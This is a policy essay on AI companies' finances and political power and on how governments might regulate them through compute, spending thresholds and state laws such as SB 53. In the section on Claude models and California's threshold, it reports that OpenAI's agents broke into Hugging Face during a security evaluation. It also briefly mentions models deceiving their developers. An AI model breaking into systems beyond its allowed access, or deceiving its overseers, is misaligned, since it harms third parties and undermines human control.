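The share count also affects how much Anthropic's value appears to have grown since its $965 billion round in May. At the offer price, the increase was 12 percent on issued shares and 54 percent on the fully diluted count. The second comparison is fairer, since valuations in private rounds usually include promised shares. But the 54 percent includes $117.6 billion of new money, and without it the increase is about 42 percent.

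### Anthropic's revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Its operating expenses in that third quarter were $17.5 billion, so it had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

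Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. These charges were more than three times the operating loss, so the core business was doing better than that loss suggests.

Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion. About $21.9 billion of that came from charges mostly tied to convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If a lender provides $100 that will convert into ten shares, and the share price rises from $10 to $30, the company owes shares worth $300. It records a $200 expense, although no cash has left the company. Anthropic's reported loss grew because investors thought the company was worth more. Over the first nine months of 2026, its net loss was $104 billion, including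 $94 billion of such charges, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Future payments are a bigger strain than past losses. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks the sum down:

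- About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.
- About $213.8 billion belongs to contracts that Anthropic can end or that have conditions still to be met, which leaves about $682 billion that is harder to escape.
- Another $150–175 billion of expected compute payments is outside the total, because those contracts set no fixed amount.

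At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the commitments due in that time. It also has to pay staff and cover other costs, so it must either keep growing or raise money from investors. Growth has been fast enough so far, but it slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

### OpenAI's smaller funding round

OpenAI had a harder time raising money that autumn. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had expected, and it cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

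Other reports gave different figures. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* put the valuation under discussion at $1.2 trillion or more, and Primack reported in late October that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI may have lowered the valuation it sought before it lowered the amount it wanted to raise. There is no sign that anyone invested at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI asked for.

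Investors transferred $11 billion to OpenAI on November 6, leaving up to $9 billion of the round to raise, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The round was still open on December 1, and no larger total had been reported. OpenAI has postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027.

The $1.25 trillion valuation is therefore based on the price paid by investors who bought about 1 percent of the company. Anthropic's offer price was tested more broadly, since investors bought more than 8 percent of its issued shares in the public offering alone.

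OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. That was true of Anthropic's shares at $83, but OpenAI was asking investors to pay more relative to revenue for slower growth. At the end of the third quarter, OpenAI's annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) was $50 billion, up 77 percent in a year. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times that revenue. Anthropic's offer price was about 22 times its annualized revenue, which had grown more than twelvefold. OpenAI's revenue figure probably reflects its most recent month and Anthropic's a whole quarter, so the real gap between the two multiples may be wider.

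In July, OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, about 13 times its annualized revenue in the autumn. Anthropic's ratio is also about 13.

### SpaceX and developers in other countries

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. The two merged in February 2026, which brought SpaceX's value to $1.25 trillion, and press reports put xAI's part at about $250 billion. SpaceX listed in June at $1.77 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth five months later. But most of SpaceX's business is rockets and satellite internet, so its share price is a poor guide to what investors would pay for xAI alone. Google DeepMind has no valuation of its own because Alphabet owns all of it.

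Independent developers outside the United States have raised much less. The French company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as its lead investor. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised roughly $600 million each, while Anthropic's public offering raised more than 150 times as much as either.

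These sums understate what China spends on frontier models. Alibaba and ByteDance fund theirs with money from their shopping, advertising and other businesses, and DeepSeek began with funding from a Chinese hedge fund.

### How suppliers finance their own customers

Anthropic's deal with the chip maker AMD is an example of circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as deliveries and use of AMD's chips reached set milestones. Anthropic can spend that money on more compute, including more AMD chips.

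At the listing, AMD made an early payment of $2.5 billion toward the $5 billion tied to milestones. Anthropic will therefore receive no new cash from the next milestones until they have covered that amount, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google's $10 billion purchase similarly halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request from Google under an earlier agreement.

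Together, these two purchases made up $12.5 billion of the $26 billion private sale. Suppliers had therefore already promised nearly half of the amount raised, but Anthropic now has that money without having to meet the original conditions.

Critics of circular financing worry that it makes demand look stronger than it is. If AMD funds a customer's purchase of its chips, its sales rise even if no outside customer has paid more for AI. But suppliers have provided a minority of the money invested in Anthropic. They contributed about 22 percent of what it raised in November. In the May round, $15 billion of the $65 billion (23 percent) came from hyperscalers under earlier commitments. Customers also paid Anthropic $17 billion in the third quarter. The circular deals have helped Anthropic grow faster, but they don't explain most of its growth.

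Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. If Anthropic were banned from making sales, Broadcom could lose a customer, a loan and an investment at once.

Rising valuations also increase suppliers' reported profits. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report that about half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from marking up their Anthropic shares. Neither company receives cash from these gains until it sells the shares, and a fall in Anthropic's valuation would reduce their reported profits.

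### What a company can spend

On September 30 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which it could use to pay lobbyists, lawyers and fines. It kept about $117 billion from the November sales after fees, for a total of about $264 billion, not counting anything it has earned or spent since September. That is about a sixth of its fully diluted value at the second day's close.

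Much of this money has other uses. Anthropic's final prospectus lists $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. Subtracting those leaves about $193 billion. That figure is cautious because sales would normally cover much of the commitments, but Anthropic would have to repay whatever it drew from its credit line.

Even the cautious figure is more than a thousand times the $140 million that the super PAC Leading the Future started with. So the difference between Anthropic's cash and its valuation hardly matters for lobbying and campaign spending. It does matter for the largest fines, because Anthropic could survive a $100 billion penalty much less easily than its $1.6 trillion valuation suggests.

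A high valuation still helps a company raise cash later, because it can sell fewer shares for the same amount. At the $2 trillion valuation that some investors had expected, Anthropic's shares would have cost about $111 each. The actual offer price valued the company about $510 billion lower, but Anthropic raised only about $31 billion less from the new shares it sold to the public. If fear of regulation caused part of that difference, it cost Anthropic money before regulators had imposed any new rules.

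Shareholders can also turn a valuation into cash by selling their shares. Those who sold in the offering received almost $2 billion, which they can spend on politics without using company funds.

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It raised $122 billion in March and at least $11 billion in November, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that it still has.

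## The view that scale puts the companies beyond control

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for this view in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They support people who oppose data centers in their towns, but think these fights distract from the larger danger that a few companies are becoming rich enough to control politics. The companies can lose many local disputes and still build what they need. Opponents mostly defeat early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead, while well-funded projects survive.

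Their main example is Saline township in Michigan, which has about 3,000 residents. Local officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued, and the township agreed to a settlement that let the project go ahead. Saline is only one case, but if other local rejections are also reversed after developers sue, Data Center Watch's count of 75 blocked or delayed projects overstates what local opposition has achieved.

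Schneier and Sanders think the companies' real aim is to capture the value produced by whole industries, including software, design and legal services. They want states to regulate AI, governments to tax AI computation, and the public to finance election campaigns and own some AI systems.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar case in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It argued that the companies protect themselves by presenting AI as a race against China, regulation as a barrier to innovation, and their own infrastructure as too big to fail. But it called their power "vastly inflated" because they were losing money and had no profitable uses for AI in sight. That claim now looks weaker, because Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly and more than covered its operating costs in the second quarter of 2026. If the companies were already powerful without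 much revenue, they should be more powerful now.

Some legislators agree. The Republican senator Josh Hawley sees a concentration of capital, information and political power "without precedent in the American experience", according to Brookings. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren says big technology companies have too much power over the economy and democracy. Criticism from senators in both parties suggests the companies do not fully control Congress, although it is much easier to criticize them than to pass a law.

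Why would money defeat a government that can tax, fine and imprison? Three older theories each supply a premise:

1. A small group with a lot at stake organizes better than a large public in which each person has little at stake.
2. Governments avoid policies that would reduce investment, even when nobody lobbies them.
3. Companies use money to gain political power and political power to make more money, so their advantage grows.

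### Why small groups win favorable rules

The first premise comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which starts from the state's power to force people to do things. An industry can use this power to keep out new rivals, hold back competing products or fix prices. It usually prefers this kind of help to a cash subsidy, which it would have to share with every newcomer.

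Voters let this happen because stopping it is not worth their time. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but oil companies stood to gain enormous sums. A legislator who refused to help ten large industries would make ten rich enemies and win few votes. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took part of this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who thought compact groups were better at getting their members to act together.

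Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads competed less with trucks because they carried freight mostly over long distances. The data fit both expectations. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks.

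Stigler's second test, of when states began to license various occupations, gave results he called "not robust". A retrospective in ProMarket criticizes him for overclaiming when he wrote that industries acquire regulation as a rule. The trucking data support the more modest claim that organized groups shape the rules. Those groups included farmers as well as railroads.

The AI industry fits Stigler's theory well in one respect. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each has a lot to lose from a strict law, while most voters would get only a small gain in safety, which they might never notice. The theory also explains why people fight data centers more readily than concentrated wealth. A data center can bring noise and higher electricity bills to a few thousand neighbors, who have good reason to organize. Concentrated wealth affects everyone a little, so few people make opposing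 it a priority.

But Stigler also thought that democracies act on preferences that a majority holds strongly. If most voters come to care a lot about AI, his theory gives much less reason to expect the companies to win.

### Why governments hold back even when nobody lobbies them

In Stigler's account, politicians respond to votes and money. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that they would favor business even if companies offered them neither. As *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarizes his 1982 article, a government in a market economy cannot order people to invest or hire, so it has to make both attractive. Politicians avoid reforms that would make investing and hiring less attractive, because those reforms lead to unemployment and slower growth. Companies have this influence through their own investment decisions, without coordinating or threatening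 anyone.

Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that an official who defers to business "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates this with Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg. The factory cost about €5 billion and was to employ 12,000 people at first, in a state with an annual GDP of about €74 billion. The state's leaders welcomed Tesla and took on the work of changing zoning plans, clearing forest and moving a railway station. Tesla built the factory under provisional permits while environmental tests and appeals continued. But the factory opened eight months late, in March 2022, so officials' enthusiasm did not remove every legal obstacle.

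AI companies are in a similar position on a national scale. A president can see without being lobbied what would happen if Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta stopped building data centers. Market declines can also serve as a warning, as when technology shares fell after the November elections. That warning was weak, though, because Anthropic still completed its share sale two weeks later.

*Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg openly threatened to register their companies outside Delaware, where many American companies are legally registered. Delaware then changed its law in ways that make it harder for shareholders to challenge deals in which company insiders have a conflict of interest. This is good evidence that a government will change a law to keep companies. But a company can move its registration by filing papers, which is much easier than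 moving a finished data center.

If Lindblom is right, public financing of election campaigns would solve only part of the problem, because politicians who didn't depend on donors would still fear a recession.

Critics thought Lindblom paid too little attention to what companies and politicians do. Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* names David Vogel among the pluralists, who see politics as a contest between many groups. Culpepper (2015) notes in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* that scholars who stressed governments' dependence on investors struggled to explain why business so often loses political battles.

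Lindblom allowed for such losses. He thought markets discouraged reform without stopping it, and in 1977 he believed that governments had been slowly gaining authority over business for decades. His premise gives a reason to expect governments to be cautious. The conclusion that companies are beyond control also requires a reason to think their advantage would keep growing.

### How money and political power reinforce each other

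The economist Luigi Zingales gives that reason in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), where he calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. A company that dominates its market has more to lose from a hostile government, so it has a stronger motive to influence politics, and it also has more to offer officials. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, a hint of a future job at JPMorgan was worth more to an official than a hint of one at Citigroup, because people doubted that Citigroup would survive.

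Large companies spend surprisingly little on lobbying. By Zingales's figures, Google spent $16 million in 2014, or about 2 cents for every $100 of revenue. He suggests that companies may win without spending much because the public is so disorganized, or that officials may cooperate because they know that angering business could ruin their later careers.

Zingales therefore recommends looking at what companies get rather than what they spend. He cites a study that found regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. His best-known example is Robert Rubin, who as Treasury secretary worked to change a law that stood in the way of Citigroup's merger with an insurer. Citigroup hired Rubin three months after he left office, for $15 million a year and with no operating responsibilities.

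If heavy and light lobbying both count as signs of power, no level of spending could count against the theory. Results are a better test, but a company can also get what it wants because officials independently agree with it. Rubin, for example, may have believed the old banking law was outdated.

Two of the conditions that Zingales thinks give a company political influence clearly apply to frontier developers. One is a strong position in the market for specialized workers. Few organizations employ people who can test the most capable models, so a government's experts may well hope to work for a developer later. The other is a noble cause that the company can link to its own interests. Frontier developers can say they are keeping America ahead of China and protecting the world from dangerous AI.

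There is less evidence so far that political power makes AI developers rich. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, mainly from customers, in a year when the president told federal agencies to stop using its products. The evidence would be stronger if favorable government treatment began to produce a large share of the companies' income. According to Schneier and Sanders, the Trump administration has signaled that it is willing to override states' objections to AI infrastructure and to let companies build on federal land.

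Zingales's history includes both failures and successes in controlling companies. The English crown gave the East India Company a 15-year monopoly in 1600, and the company kept at least part of it for 233 years through loans, lobbying and bribes. In the United States, reformers reduced the power of the industrial monopolies of the late 19th century, but it took them about four decades. They banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914 and broke up large banking and utility groups in the 1930s. Even on this account, governments can bring companies back under control, but the worry with AI is that they may not have four decades to do it.

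### What the view predicts

If the three premises are correct, they should have visible consequences:

| Prediction | Reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties are too small to matter | Companies can pay them easily and discourage enforcement | A company gives up a profitable practice because of a fine |
| Legislatures weaken AI laws before passing them | Companies organize better than voters | A strict law passes although the whole industry opposes it |
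| Officials avoid slowing investment | They fear that voters will blame them for lost jobs and growth | A government keeps a restriction after companies cut their spending |
| Courts arrive too late | Companies can delay cases while their products spread | A court stops a product before people depend on it |

The prediction about courts is that companies can hide evidence from them and use them against regulators. Zingales describes how the chemical company DuPont polluted drinking water and delayed liability for more than 30 years, partly by claiming that relevant information was a trade secret. When the Securities and Exchange Commission made it slightly easier for large investors to nominate company directors, a business group sued and won because the agency had not compared the rule's costs and benefits. The agency could have done the analysis and tried again, but it dropped the rule.

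Stigler and Lindblom both expected business to lose sometimes, so refuting the view would take repeated defeats on the questions that matter most to the companies. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic in June 2026 was one such defeat. A company beyond control would not have had to comply, though supporters of the view can point out that the controls lasted only 18 days.

### What happens when the companies disagree

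Rich companies often want different things, so their political influence may partly cancel out. The truck regulations that Stigler studied were a compromise between railroads and farmers. In a Democratic congressional primary in New York in 2026, political groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the debate over AI safety.

Schneier and Sanders reply that OpenAI and Anthropic are "fundamentally on the same side politically". Both benefit when people believe their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important problem. OpenAI's allies want light federal rules that help American companies stay ahead, while Anthropic wants stricter rules that suit its image as the responsible developer. Schneier and Sanders think this dispute distracts voters from the debate they should be having about concentrated wealth and money in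 politics.

Zingales adds that as companies grow and take more of the market, fewer companies with conflicting interests remain. Shared ownership may have a similar effect in AI, since Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

This reply is convincing where the companies' interests coincide. For example, both would probably resist a heavy tax on computation or an order to break them up. The reply is less convincing on safety rules, where the companies disagree and a legislator can gain a wealthy ally by taking either side. Anthropic's motives matter little to a legislator who needs its support to pass a law, but they matter more when the details are written, because Anthropic may favor requirements that keep out smaller rivals.

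## The view that scale makes the companies easier to govern

The opposite view is that the same concentration of money helps governments, because they have fewer companies to watch and bigger sites to inspect. Some supporters want governments to control the chips, while others want them to regulate the companies that spend the most.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build a model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes compute a particularly good point for governments to intervene. They say that governments can detect compute, deny access to it and measure it, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

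Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need space and electricity. In 2024 an AI supercomputer contained tens of thousands of chips and could use as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Its owner needed a building the size of several football fields, a cooling system and permits. The largest sites have become even easier to detect as they have grown. The record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

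But a training run can be much smaller than the largest site. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and draw roughly 40 megawatts. A run a tenth as large would need about 4 megawatts over the same period. China's data centers have a combined capacity of more than 24,000 megawatts. An inspector who found the right building still couldn't tell from outside which computations were running there, so governments would need the owner's records. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, according to 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

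Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. Information is harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Renting makes chips harder to control, since a company can use a chip in another country over the internet without importing it.

Regulators can measure compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each one works, but the total that went into a particular model is much harder to establish. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who can see the real figures, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that outside estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. After this statement, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), halved an estimate of how many chips Anthropic had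 used to train its Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Anthropic also publishes a breakdown of how it uses its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but it does so voluntarily.

The supply chain is concentrated because very few companies can make advanced chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for them and depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the processors for AI data centers. Design has since become less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it develops with Google, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Manufacturing is still a bottleneck, as Akimitsu's index shows, so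 governments have more lasting leverage over the factories and their equipment than over any one chip designer.

Sastry and colleagues suggest several ways to use these properties. Governments could require cloud companies to report large training runs, keep an international register of chips, or build limits into the hardware so that nobody can connect too many chips without permission. They disagree about which proposals would be wise, and they warn that control over compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power in governments.

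Reports from frontier developers alone would leave out most AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30 percent of the world total in 2025, and the share is probably still under half with the AI labs at Google and Meta included, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A government that wants to find unknown developers therefore also needs the cloud companies' records.

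### Export controls and smuggled chips

Governments have used the fact that chips are excludable mainly by imposing export controls. These have had some effect, if Cottier and Bye are right that they explain why Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's. But some chips still get past the controls. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China.

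Huang blamed chip smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). A few factories make the chips, but many more companies handle them afterwards. Senators worry that Chinese companies obtain the chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or rent them remotely.

Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer based in Singapore, is one of the companies suspected of smuggling chips. Nvidia is investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates but has found no proof of smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating, and Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, denies that the company knowingly broke the rules. The case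 suggests that even the manufacturer can lose track of chips after selling them, though a data center full of them may be easy to detect.

Export controls are better at limiting how much AI a country can develop and use than at stopping it from training one capable model. The 32,000 chips in the example above have less than 2 percent of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter, so a fairly small leak could supply one large training run. China may not need smuggled chips for that, because Huawei's site at Horinger could complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over five weeks if the whole site worked on one run. Serving a model to hundreds of millions of people and running thousands of experiments take far more compute.

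### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the developer instead of the chips or the model. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development (R&D) for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The rules could be light, such as a duty to publish safety tests, or as strict as those for nuclear power plants.

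They compare AI developers with banks. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight because of a decision elsewhere in the bank, whereas a pill stays the same after a drug company has tested and sold it. AI developers can likewise cause harm in ways that no test of a single model would reveal. They might hire a saboteur, let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or run hundreds of small models together that are harmless individually.

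Most existing proposals instead apply to models that took more than a certain amount of compute to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan think developers' methods change too quickly for such thresholds. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

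What counts as training is also unclear. Should a developer include the compute it used to generate practice data, or for a failed run it had to restart? If a large model discovers a better design for a small one, should some of the large model's compute count toward the small model's total? States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to choose the answers that keep them below the threshold.

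A spending trigger avoids these questions, but a developer could split its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for the largest developers, especially those that publish audited accounts after listing their shares. Chip price inflation is a harder problem, because if memory keeps getting more expensive, some companies will pass $1 billion without doing more research.

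### What the state laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) imposes most of its duties only on large frontier developers, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

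New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also has a compute threshold. Which companies a compute threshold misses depends on the kinds of training the law counts, so the conclusions below about particular models apply only to California.

| Rule | Status | Test for the company | Test for the model |
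|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | None | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute |
| California SB 53 | In force | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier for general-purpose models | In force | None | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Proposal | Over $1 billion a year on AI R&D | None |
| California SB 27 | Introduced in December 2026 | Over $1 billion a year on AI R&D | At least one model over 10²⁵ operations |

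Revenue and spending usually rise together, but not always. A start-up that had raised $5 billion but had no revenue yet would be exempt from most of SB 53, however much it spent on training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it. Anthropic easily meets both company tests. It spent about $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so even if only a quarter of that went to research, it crossed the $1 billion threshold within six months.

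### Most Claude models fall below California's line

Kaplan's statement of December 4, 2026 shows how poorly the compute test works. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. In early 2025, Anthropic had already told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that its Sonnet 3.7 model was below 10²⁶ operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Anthropic also told Mollick that it expected future models to be much bigger.

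Anthropic's figures are comparable with California's threshold only if both include the same stages of training. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold. backslashN reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the company's figures also include reinforcement learning. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

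The law probably still covers Anthropic as a company. One model above the 10²⁶ threshold is enough to make it a large frontier developer, and Nesov guesses that its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded that. Anthropic would then have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from its frontier models. But the law's other main duties apply model by model. For a Claude model below the threshold, the law encourages Anthropic to publish a transparency report and to report serious safety incidents, but doesn't require it to do either.

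In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The evaluation group METR later investigated the incident. McCandlish said that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold alone had left it outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lower threshold might not have brought the incident under California's SB 53, however, because that law treats a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or injury.

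Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden small developers and help rich ones. He says it is about 100 times below the compute used for the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By Anthropic's figures, the gap appears to be less than tenfold for most Claude models. A revenue or spending test would also exempt small companies for now, but Sacks complains that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,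 Sacks Warns* (2026).

There will be pressure to raise any fixed compute threshold as more models cross it, and to lower it as better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds on the condition that regulators update them and combine them with other measures. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

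A spending test works better because it does not depend on how efficiently a company trains its models. California's new bill, SB 27, uses one to decide which companies it covers, and otherwise requires only that they have trained one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would limit the share of compute these companies may use for frontier research. The simplest repair to SB 53 would be similar. California could keep the law's test for which companies to regulate, but apply its duties to all of their most capable models, however much compute those models took to train.

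### What happens when capability spreads

Cheaper methods are also a problem for spending tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, and many more organizations could afford it.

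Patel and Han (2026) found slower progress in a smaller experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on them, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by 3.7. Together, these gains amount to less than a doubling in efficiency each year. But the largest models used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and the study left out reinforcement learning and companies' secret methods. The sixfold estimate is probably closer to what frontier developers achieve, while the slower rate may better describe what outsiders can do with public methods.

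Supporters of regulating the big spenders can reply that these companies also use the cheaper methods, so they stay ahead. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This reply works for dangers that appear first in the most advanced models, such as new ways of deceiving their developers, but not for dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models have come out.

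Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make AI harder to govern. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter Chinese model, on a laptop. No government can recall such a model, and American regulators have little direct authority over Qwen's developer, Alibaba. American regulators can still restrict the chips Alibaba trains on, so export controls reach some developers that a spending test cannot.

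Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They expect strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. Their proposal would give governments an early look at new dangers and some time to prepare before they spread.

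### Whether governments use the leverage they have

None of this helps if a government does not want to act. At the December hearing, Senator Warren asked what Huang had done and "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). President Trump had called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive in November, and Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers the export controls, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

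The same administration has been much tougher on model developers. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Concentration made that easier because officials had only a few companies to contact, but it did not determine how they would use their leverage. Officials also have little guidance from the law. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets them decide how strict the plan is.

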